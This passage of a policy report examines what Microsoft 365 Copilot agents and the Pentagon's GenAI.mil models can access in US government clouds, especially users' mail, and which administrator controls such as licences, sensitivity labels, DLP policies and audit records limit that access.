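When Copilot launched in DoD, Carlson wrote that "agent functionality" was not available there, although the same announcement listed SharePoint agents, which answer questions about a chosen site or set of files. These may have been an exception, since Microsoft still listed them for DoD the following April. In GCC High, Microsoft at first supported only agents that developers built with a programming toolkit, as Jones explained in a December 2025 reply to a reader.

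**Researcher and Analyst.** Researcher breaks a question into steps, gathers material from work content, and writes a report with citations. It can also use the web if the agency permits it. Analyst looks for patterns in data and produces charts and written findings. In April 2026, Analyst was available in all three clouds, while Researcher was rolling out to GCC first. Nextgov's *Microsoft expands Copilot agentic tools in government clouds* (2026) reported the same availability.

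Microsoft says both tools produce material for a person to read and cannot send mail or change records. They are part of Copilot, so the user's own permissions should apply. Researcher's repeated searches could still gather scattered details about a colleague more thoroughly than one ordinary question would. Neither tool needs a person to approve each search, so the user's chance to intervene comes afterwards, when she decides what to do with the report.

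**Agent Builder** lets an employee make an agent by describing what she wants, without writing code. Carlson gives the example of an agent for new employees that answers questions using SharePoint, Teams, Outlook, the web and outside systems. The employee can share her agent with colleagues. GCC administrators have to enable agents before anyone can use the tool.

Carlson calls the answers "permission-aware", which suggests that an agent shared with a whole office shouldn't show every member what its creator can see. Microsoft's announcements describe these agents as giving answers and guidance, and don't mention sending mail. The agents mainly let ordinary staff choose which sources an assistant will search, which had previously taken a developer in GCC High.

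Microsoft also lets agencies in GCC publish agents from Copilot Studio, a more elaborate tool, to Teams and Microsoft 365. Jones describes these as vetted agents that provide guidance and "workflows", which could be checklists or processes that change records. The term alone doesn't make clear what the agents can do. Jones doesn't specify whose permissions they use or whether anyone approves their steps.

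An agency might use a connector to add data from a case-management system, so that employees could ask Copilot about cases alongside their mail. The connector lets Copilot read the imported data but not change the original records. Copilot still checks each user's access to the imported data.

Jones listed Copilot connectors as available in GCC and GCC High in April 2026. Microsoft's *Copilot connectors are available for U.S. Department of Defense environment* (2026) had the status "Launched" on 13 July. In GCC, connections to outside sources are off by default.

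In July 2025, Microsoft allowed up to 500 connected items per Copilot licence, so an agency with 2,000 licences could add one million items before buying more. By April 2026, Microsoft was giving every eligible enterprise customer an allowance of 50 million items at no extra cost. It doesn't specify whether government customers get the same allowance.

Agencies may also add personnel records. The Organizational Data Service, which Microsoft announced for GCC High while it was still in development, will import information from several human-resources systems and supply it to Copilot and other applications. An agency that has cleaned up its SharePoint sites could then make some of the same facts about employees searchable through the imported data. How much each user saw would depend on which fields the agency imported and who had access to them.

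**Agents with actions** are the clearest step beyond reading. Microsoft's *Declarative agents with Actions available in GCC High and DoD* (2026) had the status "Launched" on 20 July 2026. A declarative agent is a version of Copilot with its own instructions and knowledge sources. An action is an operation it can carry out through another program, such as looking up a case or creating a record.

A developer gives the agent a set of operations. When the user makes a request, Copilot chooses an operation that fits, supplies the details and calls the other program. It can then use the result to choose the next operation. Microsoft's examples are creating records, submitting requests and triggering business processes, all within one conversation. The entry covers only GCC High and DoD, but Microsoft had already listed declarative agents for GCC in April and included actions in its description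 of them.

Suppose Maria Ortiz's agency, from the invented example in the previous section, connects an agent to its travel system. Ortiz asks the agent to arrange the March site visit, with Daniel Reed leading it. The agent looks up the vendor's address, chooses the operation that creates a travel request, and fills in Reed's name and the dates.

If the agent signs in to the travel system as Ortiz, it can create only the requests she could create herself. If the agency has given it an account with wider rights, it might be able to change requests for the whole office. Microsoft's roadmap entry doesn't specify which arrangement agencies must use. Copilot's view-permission rule doesn't specify this either, because it covers what Copilot may show, while the travel system controls who may change a record.

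The entry doesn't list email among the actions. An agency could connect an agent to a program that sends email, and an agent without that connection might still trigger a message. In the example, the travel system might automatically notify Reed and his supervisor when the agent submits the request.

Microsoft also doesn't say whether Ortiz would see the request before the agent submits it. If she had to confirm it, she could catch a wrong date or decide to speak to Reed first. Otherwise, she might learn what the agent had done only from its reply. An agency that wants to know whether its agents can act without approval therefore has to check each agent, including the settings of the system it connects to.

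**Agents using the Model Context Protocol.** The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting AI software to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that provides a list of operations an agent can choose from. Developers can use one server with several AI products instead of building a separate connection for each.

Microsoft's roadmap entry *MCP-Based Agent Enablement for U.S. Government Clouds* (2026) originally gave June 2026 as the planned date for supporting MCP-based agents in all three clouds. Two later entries suggest that Microsoft now supports them, or nearly does. When it launched actions in GCC High and DoD in July, it included MCP tools among the ways to carry them out. On 18 August, the status of Microsoft's *Support for MCP Agents with Interactive UI Widgets in Government Clouds* (2026) changed to "Rolling out". That entry covers interactive elements,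 such as forms or buttons, that an agent can place in the chat, which would be of little use without the agents.

What an agent can do through MCP depends on the operations offered by the server it connects to. A server that only looks up regulations wouldn't let the agent send mail or edit files, while one with operations for editing case files could let it change them. A developer could add a button in the chat to ask for the user's approval, but Microsoft's announcement doesn't require this. According to the announcement, administrators will manage these agents through the Microsoft 365 admin center.

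| Tool | Whose permissions | Can it send mail or change records? | Must a person approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher and Analyst | The user's, under Copilot's general rule | Microsoft describes only reports and analyses | No approval for each search; the user decides what to do with the result |
| Agent Builder agents | Apparently each user's | Microsoft describes only answers and guidance | Administrators enable agents in GCC; no approval described for each answer |
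| Connectors | The import may use its own; Copilot checks the user's | No; they supply data to read | Administrators set up the connection |
| Agents with actions | Depends on the connection | Can create and update records; mail depends on the connected program | Not specified |
| MCP agents | Depends on the connection | Depends on the operations the server offers | Not specified |

### Copilot Cowork

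Microsoft's commercial customers also have Copilot Cowork, an agent that does longer jobs across Outlook, Teams, SharePoint and the Office applications. The user describes the result she wants, and Cowork plans the work and does it in the background. ITPro's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available*, which covered the commercial release in June 2026, reported that Cowork could send emails and manage files for the user. IDM's *Claude is now inside your M365 tenant* described an earlier preview, in which Cowork asked for approval at checkpoints before making any changes.

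Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) described new features on 17 November 2026, but by then there was no sign of a Cowork release in GCC, GCC High or DoD. Cowork was built with Anthropic's Claude models and used them by default, as Directions on Microsoft (2026) noted in June. This had been one obstacle, because Microsoft's documentation from before March 2026 excluded Anthropic's models from all three government clouds on the grounds that they lacked FedRAMP certification.

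That obstacle has since shrunk in GCC, where Microsoft scheduled Claude models to become available to licensed users from August 2026 if an administrator turned them on. Microsoft also planned to let Cowork use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to ITPro. This might eventually make Cowork easier to offer in GCC High and DoD, since Copilot already runs on OpenAI models in every government cloud. Neither step shows that Microsoft has released Cowork in any of these clouds.

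Miller (2026), in *Microsoft 365 G7 Is Here. Mostly. Sort Of*, reported that Microsoft began selling its AI-centred G7 suite on 1 October, but only in GCC. G7 is the government counterpart of the commercial E7 suite, which bundles Copilot with security products and a system for managing agents. Buying G7 wouldn't show that an agency's employees had Cowork, because commercial customers pay for Cowork separately, based on how much they use it.

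## Do GenAI.mil and the Pentagon's other AI platforms read users' mailboxes?

GenAI.mil probably doesn't read users' mailboxes. The Department of Defense and its suppliers have publicly described what each model on the portal can use, without mentioning a connection to Outlook, Teams, SharePoint or Gmail. One regular user has written that the portal's agents can't reach email, but he was writing about Google's Gemini, before the department added ChatGPT and Grok. No public document shows a mailbox connection, but one could still exist because the department doesn't have to announce every feature it turns on.

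Defense Department staff may also have Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches the mail of licensed users. An employee with both tools can ask Copilot to find a message, but to get help with it from GenAI.mil, she apparently has to put the message into GenAI.mil herself.

The two tools differ in how they get their data. User-supplied data is whatever a person types, pastes or uploads, while connected data is whatever the software picks and fetches from another system, such as a mailbox or a personnel database. The department advertised retrieval-augmented generation when it launched GenAI.mil, but that technique works with either kind of data. The software can look up passages in a file the user just uploaded or in a million files on a server, so advertising it doesn't show that the portal is connected to any other system.

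### Three companies' models on one portal

The War Department opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with Gemini for Government as its only model. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the workforce by email that it was "available on the desktops of all military personnel, civilians and contractors", according to a Pentagon report carried by Joint Base San Antonio.

Use grew quickly. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) reported that up to three million people had access by April 2026, and more than 1.3 million of them were active users. In July, *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reported 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents, citing the department's chief digital and AI officer. Those users make up more than half the workforce, but the department counts unique users, which would include people who tried the portal only once.

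The department added two more models on 31 August 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. They are ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Grok for Government, a version of xAI's Grok. Officials had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but a dispute over how the military could use it derailed the plan.

OpenAI and the department had been working on ChatGPT Mil since February. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) cites a former defence official who said that, to prepare a model for the portal, DISA builds the environment it runs in and the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out. A current official said that engineers had kept ChatGPT Mil separate from the commercial version because it handles CUI.

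OpenAI promised in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that data on the portal would stay in the government environment and that the company would not use it to train its public or commercial models. Google Cloud (2025) likewise promised not to train its public models on data from the portal. These promises concern data leaving the portal and don't address whether the portal reads users' mailboxes.

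### What each model can use

The table below lists the data sources that the department, its suppliers and users have described. "Not announced" means only that these descriptions don't include the feature.

| | Gemini for Government | ChatGPT Mil | Grok for Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uploaded files | Yes | Yes | Likely, but not specified |
| Projects | Not announced | Yes | Yes, with customisable workspaces |
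| Custom agents | Yes, through Agent Designer | Yes, as custom GPTs | Not announced; has reusable "playbooks" |
| Web search | Yes, through Google Search | "Offline Search"; sources not specified | Not announced |
| Enterprise search | Announced; sources not specified | Not announced | Not announced |
| Mailbox connection | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
| Kept between sessions | Saved chats and custom agents | Project files, conversations and custom GPTs | Projects and playbooks |

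**Gemini for Government.** The most detailed public list of features comes from the Marine Corps, which adopted the GenAI.mil portal in January 2026 through its message *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026). Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a plain-language guide to that message, says users can upload PDF, Word and plain text files. It describes retrieval-augmented generation as a way to get answers from "documents the user provides". Users can also base answers on web pages and run a "deep research" mode for longer analyses.

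In March, Google added Agent Designer, which lets users build agents by describing what they want in ordinary language. Kelly (2026) suggested in *Gemini for Government* that agents could draft "action items from team calls". This does not show that agents connect to Teams, since a user could just as well upload notes from the call.

Google's launch statement contains a stronger hint of connected data. Google Cloud promised users "Google-quality enterprise search", and enterprise search usually means searching an organisation's own systems. But the company didn't name any systems, and its suggested uses included summarising policy handbooks and picking out key terms from statements of work, which users could do with uploaded files.

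**ChatGPT Mil.** The Department of War listed "chat, files, projects, and custom GPTs" as the core features, with more to follow. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up for a repeated task, such as filling in travel forms. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told DefenseScoop about an "Offline Search capability" that gives detailed citations and that the department can update with new information. Judging by its name, it seems to search a stored collection of documents instead of the live web, but the source didn't say what the collection contains. This would fit with the comment of the official who told Nextgov that he or she liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working on text.

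In its August announcement of **Grok for Government**, the Department of War advertised workspaces, projects and playbooks that "capture and scale institutional knowledge", but didn't mention web search. When the department agreed in December 2025 to add Grok, it said users would get real-time insights from X, Musk's social network, as Townhall reported. The August announcement didn't repeat this.

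The three products also keep different things after a session ends. Gemini users can return to old conversations, according to the Marine Corps guide, but the defence contractor Silas Schaeffer complained in *Improved but incomplete*, a DefenseScoop opinion piece, that the portal had no lasting memory. Both accounts can be right if users can reopen an old chat but Gemini can't draw on it in a new one. A user-built agent also keeps its instructions and reference documents.

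ChatGPT Mil keeps the files and conversations of a months-long project together. If a user adds an email to the project, ChatGPT may be able to use it again weeks later. Grok's "persistent projects" sound similar, but the department hasn't described them in enough detail to tell whether they work the same way.

### The evidence on mail

Schaeffer's article is the only public account that deals directly with mail. Schaeffer, a contractor for the Joint Chiefs of Staff at a personnel recovery agency, built an agent to write a brief on personnel recovery news every morning. According to him, such agents could use only public sources or uploaded files and lacked the ability "to reach into internal environments like SharePoint or email". He also wanted the agent to email the brief to his team, or even just to himself, but found no way to set this up.

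His account carries some weight because he looked for the feature and was annoyed not to find it. But he is one user, writing for himself, not the department. The article refers to features that arrived in March 2026 and predates the other two models, so it is good evidence about Gemini's agents in the spring or early summer of that year and weaker evidence about anything later.

The Marine Corps guide supports him. It lists "integration of Marine Corps data sources" as a planned improvement with no fixed date, along with agents and access for other software. So in January the Marine Corps did not yet expect the portal to draw on the service's own data. The quoted phrase doesn't mention mail and could cover anything from maintenance records to SharePoint sites.

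Pentagon leaders do want to connect AI to more of the department's data. In January 2026, Hegseth gave the military services and other components 30 days to submit catalogues of their data, as Air University reported, and said "data hoarding is now a national security risk". In October, the department's deputy AI chief, Andrew Mapes, described GenAI.mil as part of an effort to make AI easier to use. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026), the platform's designers meant it to bring AI models to existing data, including repositories users previously couldn't search effectively.

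That description goes beyond uploading one file at a time, but it doesn't show that a connection is running or that the data includes mail. The same officials talked mostly about supply chains. Their office's wider data work covers 800 sources, and a department could connect all of them to an assistant without giving it access to mailboxes.

Messages could also reach GenAI.mil through other software. After March, the department released an application programming interface (API) that lets a unit's own programs send text to GenAI.mil's models and get answers back. Schaeffer reported frequent connection failures, but where the API works, a developer could write a program that reads messages through Microsoft Graph, given permission to read the mail, and passes them to GenAI.mil. The models would then receive messages that no person had selected, even if GenAI.mil had no mail connector of its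 own. No public account describes a unit doing this.

The Pentagon's GenAI Task Force also builds custom agents with soldiers, using GenAI.mil and other platforms. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reported that one of these agents cut a cyber task at the Army's 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15. Some tools that units build with GenAI.mil may therefore have different access to mailboxes than the ordinary portal does.

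A privacy impact assessment like EPA's could help settle whether the portal takes in mail. The portal's training and FAQ pages for users may be more specific than the announcements.

### Connectors that Google and OpenAI sell elsewhere

Outside the Pentagon, both Google and OpenAI sell products that can read mail. *Connect Microsoft 365 Apps (Outlook, Teams, SharePoint) to ChatGPT*, a guide for staff and students at California State University, Chico, covers the ordinary version of ChatGPT. Once users connect their accounts, ChatGPT can search their Outlook mail and calendar, Teams chats and SharePoint files. The connections are read-only and follow each user's existing permissions. With them on, ChatGPT works much like licensed Copilot.

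Google's commercial product, Gemini Enterprise, has similar links. Google Cloud's *Chat with the assistant* says the assistant can analyse SharePoint files and Outlook attachments once the user has authorised access. Another Google Cloud page gives administrators instructions for connecting Gmail. Someone who has used these products in a civilian job could easily assume that the versions on GenAI.mil do the same, because the names are almost the same.

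Google publishes a list of the Gemini for Government features that public-sector customers may use at each security level. The list has changed a good deal since the launch. In November 2025, a month before GenAI.mil opened, Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* listed the authorised sources as uploaded documents, the web, and data stores such as Google's Cloud Storage and BigQuery. The "enterprise search" that Google promised the Pentagon may therefore have meant searching material that administrators had put into those stores.

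In late July 2026, Google Cloud listed no mail connectors. By 24 September, it had added connectors for Gmail, Google Drive, Google Calendar, and Microsoft's Office 365 in GCC, GCC High and DoD. All of these connectors were authorised at FedRAMP High.

These are federated connectors, which means Gemini sends the user's query to the connected system, fetches matching items at that moment and doesn't keep them in its own index. Google also offers ingestion connectors, which copy data into Google's cloud and index it in advance. If someone deletes a file from the original system, the copy stays in the index until someone removes or updates it.

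The September change matters most to civilian agencies. One that keeps its mail in GCC could buy Gemini for Government and connect it to Office 365, so users can't tell from the product's name whether their assistant works only from uploads. The agency would have to set up the connector first, and its administrators can restrict which data sources the assistant may use.

For military customers, Google listed the same connectors as under review by DISA at Impact Level 4 and pending at Level 5, the level at which GenAI.mil runs. This suggests that the Pentagon could not yet have used them in late September, but Google's list does not reliably show what the Pentagon has switched on. It listed Agent Designer, the Nano Banana image generator and the Deep Research agent as still under review at Level 4, although people on GenAI.mil had been using them for months. The department may have approved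 those features separately, or Google may have been slow to update the list.

A feature can also work without authorisation. Google warns customers that its compliance settings don't block every unauthorised feature, so they may have to turn some off themselves. For example, it gives military customers at Level 4 instructions for removing connections to Microsoft OneDrive. A mail connector could therefore be on while its authorisation is still "pending", and only someone who can see the portal's configuration would know for certain.

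### NIPRGPT, CamoGPT and Ask Sage

Before GenAI.mil, the military services had their own chatbots. Like GenAI.mil, the Air Force's NIPRGPT ran at Impact Level 5 and used retrieval-augmented generation. The Department of the Air Force told users in its *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) that documents they uploaded to a workspace were private unless they chose to share them.

The Air Force also wrote that NIPRGPT had no access to systems outside the boundaries authorised under Defense Department or Air Force rules. This rules out a connection to a personal Gmail account but not to official mail, because the department's own mail systems presumably lie inside those boundaries. The FAQ describes uploads and doesn't mention a mailbox connection.

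By January 2026, the Marine Corps was telling its personnel that NIPRGPT was being phased out. NIPRGPT's founder, Collen Roller, had already called GenAI.mil "the next step" towards a department-wide platform, in an email quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *GenAI.mil Makes Debut as DOW Pushes Commercial AI at Scale*.

The Army had CamoGPT and a workspace from the company Ask Sage, and it reportedly blocked NIPRGPT over questions about who controls data and decides how others may use it. The Marine Corps guide lists CamoGPT as a tool Marines could keep using for approved purposes, but doesn't describe its data sources. It is therefore unclear whether CamoGPT or Ask Sage could read Army mail.

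### When users bring the mail themselves

Users can put mail into GenAI.mil without a connection to their mailboxes, by pasting it into a prompt or by saving it as a PDF and uploading it. Suppose that Lena Park, an invented supply planner, shares a mailbox with her team. To find out why a shipment is late, she saves a chain of 14 messages from that mailbox as a PDF and uploads it to a project in ChatGPT Mil.

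ChatGPT can now use only those 14 messages from the mailbox. With full Copilot, the same question could draw on thousands of messages, including some that Park has never read. Park also knows what she has uploaded, while a Copilot user sees which messages it used only when the answer arrives. Schaeffer found that large requests soon exceeded Gemini's context window, the amount of text a model can handle at one time, so users are unlikely to upload ten years of mail by hand.

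But Park may not have read every line of the file she chose. She might have overlooked an older message about a clerk who missed a deadline because he was in hospital. The Marine Corps forbids personal and health information on GenAI.mil, as the Air Force did on NIPRGPT, but such a ban works only if the user notices that information in the email chain.

The uploaded file is also a copy, and the mailbox's access rules don't apply to it. If Park moves to another office and her old team removes her from the shared mailbox, she can no longer open the messages there, but the copy in her project may remain. The copy may also remain if the team deletes the chain or an administrator limits the mailbox to fewer people. Copilot, by contrast, would lose access to the messages when Park did.

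Schaeffer described a feature that lets users send colleagues a snapshot of a chat, including its prompts and history. If Park had pasted the messages into the chat, the snapshot could show them to people who had never had access to the mailbox. Users can also share agents, but they have to add each colleague individually. If an agent's reference documents include the email chain, the agent might use it to answer a colleague's questions, even if the colleague couldn't open the original.

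Uploads that are harmless on their own can also become sensitive when combined in an AI system, and the Air Force warned NIPRGPT users that the result may even be classified. MeriTalk reported a hypothetical example from Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom. An organisation lets an AI system use maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment data and deployment plans, all properly protected. Someone then asks which units are most likely to have readiness problems in the next 60 days, and the answer is an assessment of military weaknesses that appears in none of the documents. Park could create the same problem on a smaller scale by uploading a few more email chains to her project.

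## Which controls can administrators impose, and where does each one stop?

GenAI.mil users mostly choose which messages to give the model, but Copilot searches on its own. An agency that wants to keep some mail or files away from Copilot therefore has to set limits in advance. Some controls stop an employee from opening an item, which also stops her Copilot. Others let her open the item but keep Copilot from finding it or using its text. Audit and retention settings only leave a record to check later. No documented setting keeps Copilot out of a user's own mailbox but lets it use her files.

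The table lists the controls roughly in the order that a request meets them.

| Control | Effect | GCC High | DoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences and app blocks | Remove some or all of Copilot from a user | Yes | Yes |
| Site and mailbox permissions | Stop the user, and so her Copilot | Yes | Yes |
| Hiding SharePoint sites | Stops Copilot from finding files that the user can still open | Yes | Yes |
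| Labels with encryption | Stop Copilot if the user lacks the right to copy text | Probably | Yes |
| DLP for labelled files and mail | Stops Copilot from using the text | Yes | Yes |
| DLP for sensitive prompts | Stops Copilot from answering | Yes | Yes |
| Information barriers | Unclear for Copilot | Unclear | Unclear |
| Web search policy | Stops queries to Bing | Off by default | Off by default |
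| Approval of agents and connectors | Keeps out software that nobody has approved | Varies by tool | Varies by tool |
| Mailbox limits on applications | Stop other software from reading most mailboxes | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Audit, retention and eDiscovery | Record only | Probably | Yes |

### Licences and app switches

The simplest control is to withhold a Copilot licence from an employee. This no longer keeps Copilot out of her mailbox where Microsoft has released the feature that lets unlicensed users ask Copilot about their whole inbox. Microsoft seems committed to that feature. Windows Central's *Microsoft 365 is paywalling most of Copilot in Office apps* (2026) reported that certain commercial customers without Copilot licences would lose Copilot Chat in Word, Excel and PowerPoint on 15 April 2026 but keep it in Outlook, with access to their inbox and calendar.

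To keep Copilot out of unlicensed employees' mail, an agency therefore has to block Copilot Chat as well, which takes several separate settings. In government clouds, the "pinning" setting controls only Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote. For Outlook, the Copilot app and the web version, administrators can use the Integrated Apps page to limit Copilot to a group of licensed users. Blocking it there for everyone removes it for licensed users too. Teams and the Edge browser have their own controls. Microsoft advises against blocking Copilot Chat at the network level, because this can break the Office applications.

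Administrators can also switch off parts of a licence, which Microsoft calls service plans. According to Office 365 for IT Pros (2024), one plan covered chat with work data, another covered Teams, and a third covered Outlook, Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Loop and OneNote. An agency therefore couldn't use these plans to remove Copilot from Outlook while keeping it in Word.

Switching off the chat plan doesn't remove all access to work data. Microsoft's *Updated service plan behavior for Copilot experiences*, a notice for the worldwide commercial service, describes the remaining service as mainly web-based chat with "reduced" access to organisational data in some applications.

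### Site and mailbox permissions

When an agency narrows permissions, the employee loses access along with Copilot. In SharePoint, administrators can limit a site or someone's OneDrive to members of chosen security groups. They can also run reports on who has access to what and ask site owners to review the results. Microsoft includes these tools with Copilot in all three government clouds, and an agency needs only one Copilot license to get them.

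Copilot follows folder permissions in shared and delegated mailboxes. For example, a personnel office could block staff who only handle leave requests from its investigations folder, which would also stop Copilot from reading the folder for them. Administrators can't use this control on an employee's own inbox, because she needs to open her own mail.

### Hiding SharePoint sites

Restricted Content Discovery keeps a SharePoint site out of Copilot's search without changing who can open its files. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* recommends it for high-risk sites, to give an agency time to correct the sites' permissions. It is off by default and can't cover OneDrive. On a site with more than 500,000 items, a change to the setting may take over a week to reach Copilot. Users with access to a document on a restricted site can still open it in Word and ask Copilot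 to summarise it.

At first, Copilot could still find files on hidden sites if the user owned them or had recently worked on them. In July, Microsoft (2026) announced that recently viewed, edited or shared files would no longer appear, and that Copilot's buttons would be removed from hidden sites. Microsoft didn't mention files the user owns in that notice, so some of those may still appear. The change includes GCC High and DoD, and in August Microsoft (2026) moved its expected completion from late July to late September.

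An older setting, Restricted SharePoint Search, takes the opposite approach. Administrators list the allowed sites, and Copilot's organisation-wide search covers only those. Users could still reach their own files and ones they had opened before, according to Microsoft's *Announcing Restricted SharePoint Search*. Both settings apply to SharePoint and do not affect mail.

### Labels, encryption and the right to copy text

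A sensitivity label without encryption doesn't keep an item out of Copilot's answers. Copilot shows the label beside the item it cites, and usually puts the same label on a new document it drafts from the item. The label may warn the user to be careful, but only after Copilot has used the text.

A label can also encrypt the item, which controls who can open it and what each person can do with it. The VIEW right lets a person open the item, and the EXTRACT right lets them copy text from it. Copilot acts for the user, so it generally needs the user to have both rights.

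Encryption alone doesn't exclude an item from Copilot. If a user has both VIEW and EXTRACT rights, Copilot can summarise the item for her as if it were unencrypted. If she has only VIEW, Copilot can give her a link but no summary, according to Microsoft. She also can't use Copilot in an application while the item is open there.

Users often have both rights. When an administrator sets up a label with encryption, the default permission level is Editor, which includes EXTRACT. In Outlook, the "Encrypt-Only" option includes EXTRACT, but "Do Not Forward" doesn't. Whoever encrypts an item always keeps every right to it, so if a personnel specialist sends a message marked "Do Not Forward", her own Copilot can still summarise it, but the recipient's can't.

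Two stronger forms of encryption do block Copilot. Microsoft says Copilot can't read anything protected with Double Key Encryption, which the company sells for an organisation's most sensitive data. Copilot also won't return mail encrypted with S/MIME, an email security standard, and isn't available in Outlook while such a message is open.

Labels and encryption don't always restrict Copilot. If someone encrypts a labelled file separately from its label, Copilot's chat can return the content to a user who has only the VIEW right. Copilot in the Edge browser can use an encrypted message open in the current tab, even if the user lacks the EXTRACT right, unless the agency has a DLP policy for Edge. Messages and files in a Teams team or SharePoint site don't inherit its label. Copilot also doesn't recognise labels that protect Teams chats, or labels on data imported through connectors.

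Microsoft scheduled label support for Copilot in GCC for March 2025 and had launched it in DoD by October, according to two of its roadmap entries (Microsoft, 2025). Neither entry covers GCC High. Labels probably work with Copilot there too, because Microsoft later released DLP controls for GCC High that depend on them.

### Data loss prevention policies

A DLP policy can keep an item's text from Copilot even when the user has both rights. An administrator chooses a label, such as "Personnel Investigation", and the policy blocks Copilot from processing any item with that label, whether or not the item is encrypted.

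Microsoft had released this control in all three government clouds (GCC, GCC High and DoD) by January 2026. One roadmap entry (Microsoft, 2025) covers labelled mail in all three. For other labelled content, *Data Loss Prevention* (Microsoft, 2025) covers GCC and DoD, and a separate entry (Microsoft, 2025) covers GCC High.

An item excluded by a DLP policy can still appear as a citation because the policy doesn't remove it from search. Practical 365's *Stop Microsoft 365 Chat Accessing the Content of Confidential Documents* (2024) explains that administrators can't use the policy to stop Copilot from finding a document, but can stop it from using the content. The user may therefore get a link to the item without a summary. A link that shows a title such as "Misconduct inquiry: Daniel Reed" still reveals sensitive information, so an agency that relies on DLP should also keep names out of subject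 lines and file names.

In an April 2026 copy of its documentation, Microsoft lists several limits on the control:

- It covers only mail sent on or after 1 January 2025, which currently leaves out more than eight of the ten years of mail that EPA keeps for ordinary users.
- It doesn't cover calendar invitations.
- It covers files stored in SharePoint and OneDrive. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* extends it to files stored elsewhere, such as on a laptop, but only in the worldwide service and GCC.
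- A change to a policy can take up to four hours to reach Copilot.

It is also unclear whether the policy applies when a user opens a labelled message in Outlook and asks for a summary. Microsoft's documentation names Word, Excel and PowerPoint but not Outlook. However, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025) cites an April 2025 Microsoft notice that extended the protection to Outlook. An agency can settle this by sending a labelled test message.

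Another kind of DLP rule checks the prompt. If an employee types a Social Security number, for example, Copilot refuses to answer and doesn't use the number in a search. Microsoft had launched this rule in GCC, GCC High and DoD by 10 August 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). It also covers agents that agencies build in Copilot Studio and publish to Copilot. The rule checks only typed text, so an employee could upload a spreadsheet of Social Security numbers without triggering it.

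An agency may also have a DLP policy that isn't blocking anything yet, because administrators can run a policy in simulation mode to see what it would catch. The default Copilot policy announced by Microsoft (2025) starts in that mode.

### Information barriers

Information barriers are rules that keep groups within one organisation from communicating or sharing files with each other. An agency might put one between its investigators and the office they are investigating.

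Microsoft's security guidance for Copilot mentions information barriers only in connection with Channel Agent, an assistant that answers questions in a Teams channel. Channel Agent doesn't support them and may return information from the other side of a barrier. Microsoft lists this as a difference between Channel Agent and Copilot, which suggests that Copilot supports them, but an agency that depends on a barrier should test whether it works with Copilot.

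Channel Agent checks the permissions of the user who asks but not those of everyone else in the channel, so it can summarise a file in front of people who can't open it. It warns the user of this risk. DLP policies can't stop it from summarising labelled files, but administrators can turn the agent off.

### Web search

The web search policy controls what Copilot sends to Bing and has no effect on what it reads in the tenant. Web search stays off in all three government clouds until an administrator turns it on. Microsoft's stated reason, in its GCC High announcement, is that sensitive government information should not leave that cloud's compliance boundary.

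Administrators can allow web search for everyone or only for certain users. According to Microsoft, they can also block it in chats that use work data while allowing it in web-only chats. That would suit an agency whose staff need public information but whose mail contains many personal details.

Microsoft removes the user's and tenant's identifiers from each query that Copilot sends to Bing, but the query can still name other people. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks what a coworker decided about shipping a product, and the query includes the coworker's name and the subject of the decision. These queries fall outside the data protection agreement that covers prompts and answers, and outside Microsoft's compliance commitments under HIPAA, the U.S. health privacy law. Administrators can search the exact queries only after Bing has received them.

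### Agents, connectors and other software

Administrators usually approve an agent or connector once, before anyone uses it, and don't review each question that follows. Some developers' agents query Microsoft 365 data through Work IQ, the layer that Copilot also uses. In its setup instructions for one such tool, Microsoft requires a Global Administrator, the most powerful administrator role, to consent for the tenant. *Work IQ Governance Reference*, a guide published outside Microsoft, points administrators to a registry in the Microsoft 365 admin center where they can view agents' tools.

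Those setup instructions also require a Copilot licence for anyone who uses the agent. But Microsoft (2026) announced that from 16 June, agents could use Work IQ without Copilot licences, and agencies would pay by use. It is unclear whether this change has reached the government clouds.

For connectors, administrators mainly decide what to import. Copilot ignores any labels or encryption the records had in their original system. If an import was a mistake, administrators can disconnect the source.

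Access policies can limit which mailboxes are open to software with an application permission. They are the closest thing to a control for individual mailboxes, but they don't limit Copilot, because it searches as the signed-in user. Agencies in GCC High and DoD would also need to confirm that these policies work there.

### Audit, retention and eDiscovery

Audit records show when an employee used Copilot, in which application, and which files it drew on, with their labels. According to Microsoft's security guidance, they don't contain the text of the employee's question or the answer. Another Microsoft page lists prompts and responses among the contents of audit records, but the security guidance is more specific and probably right. To read the text, investigators use eDiscovery, the tools for searching mail and files in legal cases and internal inquiries.

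Microsoft originally put Copilot exchanges under the same retention policies as Teams chats, so an agency that deleted chats after 30 days could have deleted its Copilot records too. Microsoft has since revised these policies, and agencies should check which ones now apply. If several do, the longest retention period is used.

Records of Copilot use have gaps. When a user asks Copilot about a shared mailbox in Outlook, Microsoft saves the conversation to the user's own account, so an investigator who searches only the shared mailbox won't find it. In Teams, if transcripts are off, the agency can't audit, retain or search Copilot exchanges. Audit records don't show whether Copilot used a transcript in its answer or which device was used.

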